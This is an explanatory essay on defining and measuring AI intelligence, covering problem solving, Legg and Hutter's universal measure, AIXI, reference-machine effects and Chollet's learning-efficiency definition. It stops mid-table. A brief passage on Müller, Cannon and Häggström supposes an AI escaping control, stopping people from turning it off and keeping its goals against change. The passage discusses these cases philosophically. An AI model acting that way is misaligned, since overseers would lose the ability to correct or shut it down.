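# Intelligence as General Problem-Solving Ability, and What "Superhuman" Can Mean for AI

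## What problem-solving ability means and how it could be measured

Calling an artificial intelligence (AI) system "superhuman" means that it does something better than humans do. This is easy to check for a chess program, which can play strong human players under ordinary rules. Calling a system's intelligence as a whole superhuman assumes that intelligence is an ability to solve many kinds of problems, that this ability is measurable, and that human performance marks a usable point on the scale. Any of these assumptions could be false.

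Researchers usually use the related word "superintelligence" to mean an AI far better than humans in virtually every domain, but usage is unsettled. In September 2026 President Donald Trump proposed that US government documents call AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do so (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers the same systems that US law already classed as artificial intelligence. Federal agencies are therefore now supposed to call even a program that recommends films super intelligence, while Californian agencies still call it artificial intelligence under a contrary order from the state's governor.

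### Problems, domains and general ability

A problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of permitted steps. A solution is a sequence of permitted steps that leads from the starting state to the goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, three disks of different sizes start on the leftmost of three pegs, stacked with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to the rightmost peg, in the same order. The player may move only one top disk at a time and may never place it on a smaller disk. The puzzle has 27 possible arrangements, and the shortest solution takes seven moves.

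Many everyday problems lack an agreed test for having reached the goal or a complete list of permitted steps. A shopkeeper who wants a better business has neither. Psychologists call such problems ill-defined. People solve them all the time, but the results are harder to score, so it is harder to establish that one solver did better than another.

A domain is a class of related problems, such as chess, algebra or diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays. People choose the boundaries between domains. One researcher may treat board games as a single domain while another counts chess and Go separately, so whether a system beats humans "in most domains" depends on how researchers divide them.

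A narrow system performs well in one or a few domains and is useless outside them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. General ability is the ability to solve problems in many domains, including ones nobody prepared the solver for. Without that last condition, engineers could combine a hundred narrow programs and call the result general.

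Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with J. C. Shaw, created the General Problem Solver in 1957 as an early attempt to build general ability into a machine. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is an early account of it. The textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* explains that Newell and Simon thought of problem solving as a search through a "problem space", the set of all states that a solver can reach by permitted steps. The program searched this space by means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a step that would reduce it. If something blocked that step, the program made removing the obstacle a new, smaller goal and applied the same procedure to it.

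In the Tower of Hanoi, the program first finds the most important difference between the start and the goal, which is that the largest disk is not on the right-hand peg. Two disks lie on top of it, so the program sets a new goal of moving them to the middle peg. The medium disk cannot move until the small one is out of the way, so the small disk must first go to the right-hand peg. Nothing blocks that move, so the program makes it and then works back up through the goals it had set aside.

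The same procedure can search for proofs if the disks and pegs are replaced with the formulas and inference rules of logic, so in that sense the method was general. In practice it worked only on small, well-defined puzzles, for two reasons. People had to describe each problem to the program in full, including which steps reduce which differences, and nobody can write such a description for most real tasks. The number of possible sequences of steps also grows exponentially with their length. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five by each player) means considering about 35<sup>10</sup>, or almost three thousand trillion, continuations. Because a method that is general in form can still produce a narrow ability, the way to find out how general a solver is is to look at the problems it actually solves.

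### Problem solving among the definitions of intelligence

Not everyone agrees that intelligence is problem-solving ability. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Only ten contain the word "problem". Twice as many refer to an environment, usually one that an intelligent being adapts to or succeeds in. Nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers mention goals, compared with two of the 35 from psychologists. Learning is also a frequent theme, especially in the dictionaries.

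The definitions that do mention problems add different conditions. The psychologist Walter Bingham required the problems to be new. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, required them to be hard. Howard Gardner, who argued for several separate intelligences, required the solutions to be valued by a culture. A solver can meet one of these conditions but not another. For example, a calculator that multiplies twenty-digit numbers solves problems that are hard for people but not new.

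Defining intelligence as problem-solving ability is closer to other definitions of intelligence than the differences in wording suggest. Legg and Hutter found strong similarities among existing definitions and condensed them into their own, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Problem solving fits this description, since a problem has a goal, and its starting state and permitted steps form a small environment. Learning and adaptation are harder to include in problem solving, because a solver can have many stored solutions and still be unable to add new ones.

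Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that would allow fair comparison of humans with machines, and considers six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Chen judges them by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for turning an everyday concept into a scientific one. The new concept should stay close to the everyday one, have exact wording, help scientists find laws and make measurements, and be simple. Defining intelligence as running speed over 100 metres, for example, would be exact and simple but would fail the first requirement.

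Complex problem solving has several advantages as a definition of intelligence. Almost everyone understands it without training. It applies to other species, and biologists already study birds and dogs by giving them problems under controlled conditions. It also fits how AI developers work, since their standard tool for comparing systems is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. IQ tests also consist of problems, so the definition includes them as a special case. For humans, the definition has some statistical support. Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between scores on intelligence tests and scores on complex problem-solving tasks, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This support is limited, because differences in one score account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in the other, so the two kinds of test are far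 from interchangeable.

Chen mainly objects to the word "complex". The definition needs some such word because simple problems don't distinguish intelligent solvers from others. Certain slime moulds, for example, can find the shortest path through a maze, but they aren't considered intelligent. But complexity depends on the solver. Most people can use scissors without thinking, which many machines could not do, while long multiplication is harder for most people than for machines. Psychologists have tried to address this with "microworlds", simulations in which a participant must, for instance, bring a shop to a certain revenue while researchers record every decision. Even there, the difficulty varies between people, and varies more between a person and a machine. Listing the problems instead of calling them "complex" would make the definition exact, but every result would then hold only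 for that list.

A list of problems raises what Chen and others call the narrow and general dilemma. If one system solves a single kind of problem very well and another solves many kinds fairly well, the definition gives no rule for deciding which is more intelligent. Chen's examples of the specialist are Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players. The dilemma still applies to today's large language models. They handle questions in algebra, law and medicine, but their results differ a good deal from one domain to the next, so any overall judgment depends on how much each domain counts.

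Chen also objects that solving a problem often takes more than a mind. A person inside a very strong, precise robot can solve many problems that they could not solve without it, but they are no more intelligent. This is a stronger objection to careless comparisons than to the definition, because an examiner can give both solvers the same equipment or set problems in which strength and speed of movement do not matter. Intelligence is harder to separate from equipment in an AI system, because it is not obvious which of the two its vast memory should count as.

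The objection most relevant to superhuman AI is that examiners may be unable to check the answers. Comparing two very able solvers requires very difficult problems, which may have no right answer or one the examiners don't know. Chen imagines machines that quickly solve everything humans can set them, so that nobody could tell from the answers which machine was better. This objection is serious for questions of policy or ethics, but weaker where a solution is easier to check than to find. A spectator who could never have found a chess program's moves can still see that it won, and a reader can verify each line of a proof they could not have discovered.

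Chen ultimately prefers a definition of intelligence that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. Applying this definition still requires choosing what to predict and how to score the predictions, which amounts to setting problems. Problem solving therefore remains the natural starting point for comparing machines with people, provided that whoever makes the comparison states which problems they used.

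### Capability and performance

A system's capability is what it can do, which people can't observe directly and instead infer from its performance, meaning what it did on a given test. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction for humans. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Hans Eysenck distinguishes the biological basis of mental ability from its expression in everyday behaviour, and both from a person's performance on tests.

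A test score can understate or overstate ability. A person who cannot read, or does not speak the examiner's language, may score badly on an IQ test and still be more intelligent than someone who scores well. An AI system may likewise score below its ability because of a confusing instruction or a missing tool. As an example of a score that overstates ability, Chen describes two AI agents, A and B, that take the same test, when only A's training data happened to include material related to it. A may then score higher even though B is better at everything else. This is very hard to rule out for current systems because developers train them on so much text.

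A statement about capability is therefore a prediction about problems outside the test. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) lists as the first requirement of such a theory that it should predict how a problem solver will perform on specified tasks. Chen's condition for a good test is similar. If one solver does better than another on the test, it should also be likely to do better in similar real-world situations, other things being equal.

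### What the numbers allow

Even a good test's scores need interpreting, because numbers can carry very different amounts of information. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types that researchers still use.

| Type of scale | What the numbers convey | Everyday example | A claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (nominal) | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts | "That is another player" |
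| Ranks (ordinal) | Order | Finishing places in a race | "She was faster than he was" |
| Equal intervals (interval) | Order and size of gaps | Temperature in Celsius | "It warmed as much today as yesterday" |
| True ratios (ratio) | Order, gaps and a real zero | Weight in kilograms | "This bag is twice as heavy" |

Temperature shows why "twice" needs the last type of scale. The Celsius reading on a 20°C day is twice that on a 10°C day, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. The ratio depends on the scale because each scale's zero is set by convention. Zero kilograms, however, means no weight at all, so a bag that is twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds.

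No intelligence test has a zero of this kind. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and base other scores on their distance from that average, so a score shows a person's position relative to other people. An IQ of 140 therefore doesn't mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. Five points at one place on the scale also need not represent the same gain in ability as five points at another. Chen argues that a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large advance for an AI system but look trivial on a scale built around humans.

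A count of solved problems has a true zero, but the ratio between two systems' counts depends on which problems are on the test. Suppose system A solves 40 problems on a test of 100 and system B solves 80, twice as many. If the examiner adds 100 easy problems that both systems solve, the totals become 140 and 180. B still ranks ahead, but its advantage falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.3, though neither system has changed. In a passage that Giella quotes, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That figure has no definite meaning unless it refers to something with a true zero, such as the time or money a task takes.

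Saying that one system is more intelligent than another requires much less, because the systems only have to be ranked. The same is true of "superhuman" in its basic sense. A chess program is superhuman if it ranks above the human players in question, by any margin. But ranking systems within each domain does not automatically rank them across domains. If one system is better at algebra and another at diagnosis, neither is the better problem solver overall until someone decides how much each skill counts. Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence is an attempt to set such weights by a mathematical rule.

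## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to measure people, dogs, robots and programs on one scale, without relying on personal judgment to decide how much each skill should count. They summarized existing definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that summary mathematically. The resulting formula gives every possible agent a single number without using human performance as a reference.

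### From a definition to a formula

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. The two take turns. The environment produces an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent can learn what its goal is only from the rewards. Legg and Hutter compare this to animal training, in which a trainer uses treats to convey a task that can't be explained to a dog in words.

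In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a capable agent notices this from the results and changes its guess.

An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it collects there, averaged over chance events. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1, so success lies between 0 and 1.

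Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as all environments that a computer program can simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The usual next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the expression 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Test makers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must also choose between explanations, and it usually scores higher on this measure if it tries the simple ones first.

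To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high K, because hardly any program shorter than the string itself will produce them. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so an environment with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with K = 20 has a weight of about one millionth. The full formula is:

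Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter multiply the reward V that the agent π can expect in each environment μ by that environment's weight, then add up the results. They call the total, Υ, the agent's universal intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply because it concerns performance averaged equally over all problems, and these weights are unequal.

The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how hard it is. An environment can behave in very intricate ways and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment is easy, but it gets little weight because it is complex.

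Legg and Hutter checked the formula by reasoning about how it would rank some simple agents. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores little elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded would therefore outscore it. Remembering two steps instead of one would raise the learner's score, because it could then succeed in environments that reward alternating between two actions. Looking ahead would raise it further. In a playground environment, resting at the foot of a slide gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives nothing at first and much more on the way down, so only an agent that plans will reliably choose to climb.

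### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, is at the top of the scale. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and uses the weights 2<sup>−K</sup> as probabilities. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by discarding each program whose output no longer matches what has happened. At every step, AIXI considers all the futures that the remaining programs allow and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

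An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect if the weights give the probability of being in each environment. AIXI chooses its actions to maximise this quantity, so it scores highest almost by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI still does not earn the most reward in every environment. A program built for chess can beat it in the early games, because AIXI first has to find out what game it is playing.

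Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate K in general, and even if one could, examining every possible future would take far too long. AIXI is still useful as an upper limit, since it shows what a perfect score on the measure would require.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so to define K, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to measure program lengths. It must be a universal Turing machine, which can run any program that any other computer can run. Many machines meet this condition, and the choice between them can change which agent scores higher.

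Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1 | 0.6 | K = 2, weight 1/4 | K = 3, weight 1/8 |
| Environment B | 0 | 0.6 | K = 3, weight 1/8 | K = 3, weight 1/8 |
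| Environment C | 0 | 0.6 | K = 5, weight 1/32 | K = 3, weight 1/8 |
| **Specialist's score** | | | **0.25** | **0.125** |
| **Generalist's score** | | | **0.244** | **0.225** |

On the first machine, the specialist wins narrowly despite failing completely in two of the three environments, because A has more weight than B and C together. On the second machine, the three programs happen to be equally long, and the same generalist easily beats the same specialist. To win, the generalist would have to earn about 0.62 in each environment on the first machine, but only more than a third on the second.

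The invariance theorem partly solves this problem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes K by no more than a constant. In the example, no value of K changes by more than two bits. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so two bits are enough to make environment C count four times as much. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

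*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a universal prior, which assigns a positive weight to every computable environment. Leike and Hutter took an arbitrary computable policy, such as "do nothing", and built a prior around it. This "dogmatic prior" puts about half its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the agent departs from it. They proved that AIXI with this prior will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward ε from doing so. While it follows the policy, AIXI can't learn that the punishment isn't real, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out.

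Several results about the intelligence measure follow, each of which holds for any ε above zero, however small:

- Whatever prior the measure uses, an AIXI with some other prior scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- Whatever prior AIXI uses, there is a version of the measure on which it scores at most ε while some other agent scores at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a version of the measure on which it comes within ε of the highest possible score.

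Leike and Hutter also proved that if only a fixed number of steps count, some version of the measure gives all policies the same score. Another of their theorems shows that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any policy they can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a rival. A policy that did so would rank higher whatever the weights. Since none does, the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

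A bad reference machine does much less damage to a system that only predicts than to one that also acts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that, for computable sequences, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it receives the right answer whatever it predicted, but an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. This is why no invariance theorem can protect AIXI from a bad choice of machine.

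These results show that rigged reference machines exist, and Leike and Hutter call the ones they built unnatural. The results do not show that two sensible machines would lead to conflicting assessments of real systems, but nobody has defined a sensible machine. One possible rule would admit only machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard. The rule would also fail to exclude every rigged machine. By Leike and Hutter's bound, a machine with a dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01 needs at most seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, and the translation in the other direction can also be fairly short if the policy is simple.

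### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

Since K is not computable, neither is universal intelligence. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing which shorter candidates eventually print it, and some candidates run forever with no sign that they will never stop. Legg and Hutter reply that they are defining intelligence, which is separate from testing for it. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, but statisticians test for many. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could design a patterned sequence that passed, and it would count as random.

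This is a good defence of the definition, but anyone who wants to compute a score still needs an approximation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes a method for very small objects, in which researchers run huge numbers of short programs and count how often each output appears. The estimates depend on the kind of machine that runs the programs, so researchers again have to choose one.

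Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating K by generating random programs in a language with eight basic symbols and using each program as an environment. Each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being drawn, so random sampling gives the environments roughly the right weights. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and scaled scores so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

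Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 samples. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that only tracked the average reward of each action up to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI ranked lower because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn, while the others kept their order. The ranking therefore depended on how long the agents had to learn, which the test's designers chose. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic design and expected that a very different language would favour different skills. For example, a language built around logical rules would make logical environments more common.

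Legg and Veness also mention a related test in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm that keeps a table of past rewards. The test used small, randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score very highly, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. If they don't, a modest program could be "superhuman" on this kind of scale and still be useless for almost everything people do.

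The C-test, from 1998, is simpler. Test-takers find the missing letter in a series, as in many IQ tests, but the difficulty of each question is calculated mathematically. Legg and Hutter give the example "a, d, g, j", which has a complexity of 9 and the answer m. Another, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a forward series and a backward one. Instead of K, the test uses Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Slow programs then count as complex, and the shortest fast one can be found by searching, though this takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion others. The C-test also leaves out a large part of intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, because the person or program taking it only predicts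 and never acts.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces the C-test's tiny reference machine with a language model. The "programs" are descriptions in ordinary language, and a description takes more bits when the model assigns it a lower probability after the start of the series. The series "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" is easy because a model with some knowledge of geography can use a short description such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A machine with no knowledge of the world would need a much longer program. When twelve models took the test, success fell as calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The models' scores also correlated with an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI (0.76).

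This approach helps with Chen's worry that examiners may be unable to check a superhuman system's answers. The examiner starts from a solution and builds the problem around it, so a fairly weak model can set and check questions that much stronger models fail. Hernández-Orallo reports that the test has a range of about 190 bits containing verified questions too hard for the strongest model tested, GPT5Sol. The scale also has a true zero, which IQ lacks. But the number of bits depends on the reference model, whose knowledge comes from human culture, so the test is more relevant to human concerns but lacks the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted.

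### Computing cost and the form of goals

The formula does not account for the computing power an agent uses. An impossibly large table of precomputed answers would score as highly as an elegant algorithm that made the same choices. Several other definitions, including one by Newell and Simon, mention limits on time or resources. Legg and Hutter defend leaving these limits out by imagining a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. They argue that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency, the intelligence an agent achieves per unit of computation, as a separate quantity. The formula does account for how quickly an agent learns from experience, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way.

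Their answer is reasonable if the question is what a system can achieve. It also means a high score alone would not show whether a system was practical to use, so a comparison with humans would need to separately state the resources the system uses.

Another objection is that not every goal is a reward. Legg and Veness say that practically any problem fits the framework, from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel. This is easy to accept for chess, because the rules determine who has won. But somebody has to supply a rule for scoring novels, and that is the difficult part of any ill-defined problem. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is an interpretation of what happens in the world. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system to do the interpreting, but they make this system part of the environment for simplicity. They do not give the agent control over its own reward,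 because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition takes as given both the goal and the boundary between the agent and its environment. In their view, general intelligence begins with finding the problems to solve. The measure can partly account for this. An environment could reward an agent for useful discoveries and let it choose what to investigate, so an agent that chose good problems would receive more reward. But the measure cannot cover how an agent comes to have its most basic goal, because each environment fixes that goal in advance.

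Weinbaum and Veitas also argue that the definition leaves out environments where other intelligent agents change in response to the agent being measured. Genewein and colleagues disagree because the set of computable environments includes ones that change and ones that contain other computable agents. However, AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this by letting the agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

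### Pursuing goals and questioning them

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people use "intelligence" for two different abilities. General intelligence, the kind humans have, includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. Instrumental intelligence is skill at pursuing fixed goals, and Müller and Cannon think Legg and Hutter's definition describes this kind. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

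Müller and Cannon distinguish general from instrumental intelligence to challenge an argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. One premise of that argument is that AI may surpass human intelligence and escape human control. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They think the first premise is about general intelligence and the second about instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion does not follow. A chess program that thinks only about chess moves threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things beyond the board, such as its electricity supply and how to stop people turning it off. If it can do that, they ask why it could not also consider whether winning at chess is worth the harm.

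Whatever effect this has on the argument about risk, it doesn't undermine the measure, which is meant to cover only instrumental intelligence. Each environment has its own rewards, and an agent's score depends on how much reward it collects. An agent that gives up a battle to win a war scores higher if the environment rewards winning the war, so the measure covers much of what the general does as well as the foot soldier's skill. But an agent that refused to fight because it judged the war to be wrong would gain nothing unless the environment happened to reward refusal. A high score therefore shows that an agent is good at achieving its goals, but not whether it would ever question them.

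Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, doubts that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out a second kind of intelligence. He finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but it would need a standard for comparing that goal with others, and its standard is the goal itself. An AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would compare goals by how many paperclips each leads to, and would usually keep the one it has. But if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal, changing might produce more paperclips.

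Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider an idea from accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether it is better to keep promises. But if "better" means "leads to more wins" to it, it will reject the idea whenever keeping promises doesn't affect its wins, much as an intelligent person rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether some moral claims are true whatever an agent wants, and whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would act on them. Häggström leaves the first question open. Until philosophers settle it, a top score on the measure cannot establish that a system is superhuman at ethical reasoning, because somebody would first have to decide which ethical conclusions earn a reward.

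### How Google DeepMind uses the measure

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses their measure to describe progress from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally, and they do not calculate it for any system. They take from it the idea of a continuum with a theoretical end point, AIXI. This means they do not need to locate human-level AI or superintelligence exactly, provided that the gap between the two is large. With ideal algorithms, the measure also rises smoothly as computing power grows, but they expect real systems to have uneven profiles compared with people.

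They also consider the complaint that "all computable tasks" is too broad, since most such tasks mean nothing to anyone. One solution is to count only tasks of current or future human interest, but this would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. A gentler option is to keep every task but make those of human interest more probable. Changing the reference machine could do this, because a task counts for more on a machine where its program is short. The measure's dependence on the reference machine undermines it as a neutral standard but can also make it more relevant, provided people once again decide which problems matter.

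Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure together, judged by the total reward the resulting system earns as it learns. Researchers would have to give AIXI the same training data before comparing it with a model that has finished training. A more specialised learner might still do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the range of tasks widened. A similar problem arises with people, because an adult brings years of learning to a test and the score alone does not separate what they already knew from how well they learn.

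## Skill compared with the ability to learn new skills

Legg and Hutter's measure gives an elegant algorithm and an impossibly large table of precomputed answers the same score if both make the same choices. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is a mistake. In their view, a system that only looks up stored answers isn't intelligent, however many problems it solves, so a definition of intelligence needs a further condition.

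### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too easy to fool. In the 1960s, people had confided in a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and sending back stock replies. He therefore removed the judge's opinion from the test and defined conversational intelligence as a system's ability to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type.

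Block then described a machine that would meet even this definition. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and sends the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with the three lines so far and sends the fourth. It does nothing else. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

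1. Suppose that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever comes.
2. The machine with the complete table has this capacity.
3. The machine isn't intelligent. It finds lines and copies them, and its programmers did all the thinking.
4. Therefore intelligence is more than this capacity, and it depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

Block was asking whether a system thinks at all, not how intelligent it is compared with others. He also did not require it to think as humans do. He imagined Martians who behave just like people but whose minds work differently, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

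One reply is that nobody could build the table. If a person had only ten things they might type at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This does not refute Block, because the first premise is about what intelligence is, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to defeat it. But the reply is useful to people who test real systems. Since no table could cover a long conversation with unpredictable turns, a system that handles one well must be doing something other than looking up answers in a table. A short, fixed test gives no such assurance, because a table of 1,000 answers fits on any phone. A system whose training data included a benchmark's answers may do well on it in much the same way.

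*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published response to Block, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not to the process inside it. Looking for a difference in behaviour makes some sense. For example, a machine whose table was completed last year could not bring up this morning's news, and nothing that happens to the machine will add a line to the table. This suggests a condition that Block did not propose, that an intelligent system must be able to acquire new skills as well as use the ones it has.

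### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. By this definition, intelligence produces skill, but a system can have skill without intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. A chess program that plays well may not be, because its developers may have supplied the skill. Chollet argues that developers can give a system any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

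In simplified form, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill the system must reach on a task, and ω is the value the examiner places on reaching it. GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might receive, and training that never produces the required skill adds nothing to the score.

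Chollet defines GD, P and E using the same measure of complexity as Legg and Hutter, the length of the shortest program that produces something. He calls the shortest program that performs the task well enough the solution, and expresses each quantity as a proportion of the solution's length.

- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already contains when training begins. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
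- **Experience** is the relevant information that training provides and the system does not yet have. If a slow learner fails to absorb a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts again.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part of the solution that would still be missing if someone had both the starting system and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also labelled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that remembers the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one would have been right. Chollet wants to give learners credit for handling tasks like this, where the simplest rule that fits past examples is not enough.

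Suppose the solution to some task is 100 bits long. The starting system supplies 20 of them, so P is 0.2. Training provides 50 bits of new, relevant information, so E is 0.5. If the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training examples together still lack 35 bits, GD is 0.35. Dividing GD by the sum of P and E, 0.7, gives 0.5, which the examiner multiplies by the skill and its value.

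Block's machine contains the whole solution from the start, so its P is close to 1 and its GD is close to 0. It therefore scores almost zero despite its perfect skill. Chollet's definition is consistent with Block's argument that two systems can behave identically and differ in intelligence, but it measures the difference by what each system needed to acquire its skill.

By the same reasoning, someone who can already do a task gets no credit for it, so a doctor's score at diagnosis depends on whether the examiner counts learning from birth, from the start of medical school or from yesterday. The formula requires a starting point but gives no rule for choosing one.

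### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose two learners, A and B, practise telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones until each gets 95 per cent of new specimens right. A needs 10 examples and B needs 10,000. For simplicity, assume that every example carries the same amount of information, that both learners begin with knowledge equivalent to 10 examples, and that the task is equally difficult for both.

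| Learner | Priors | Experience | Total | Efficiency compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | About 500 times |
| B | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 | Equal |
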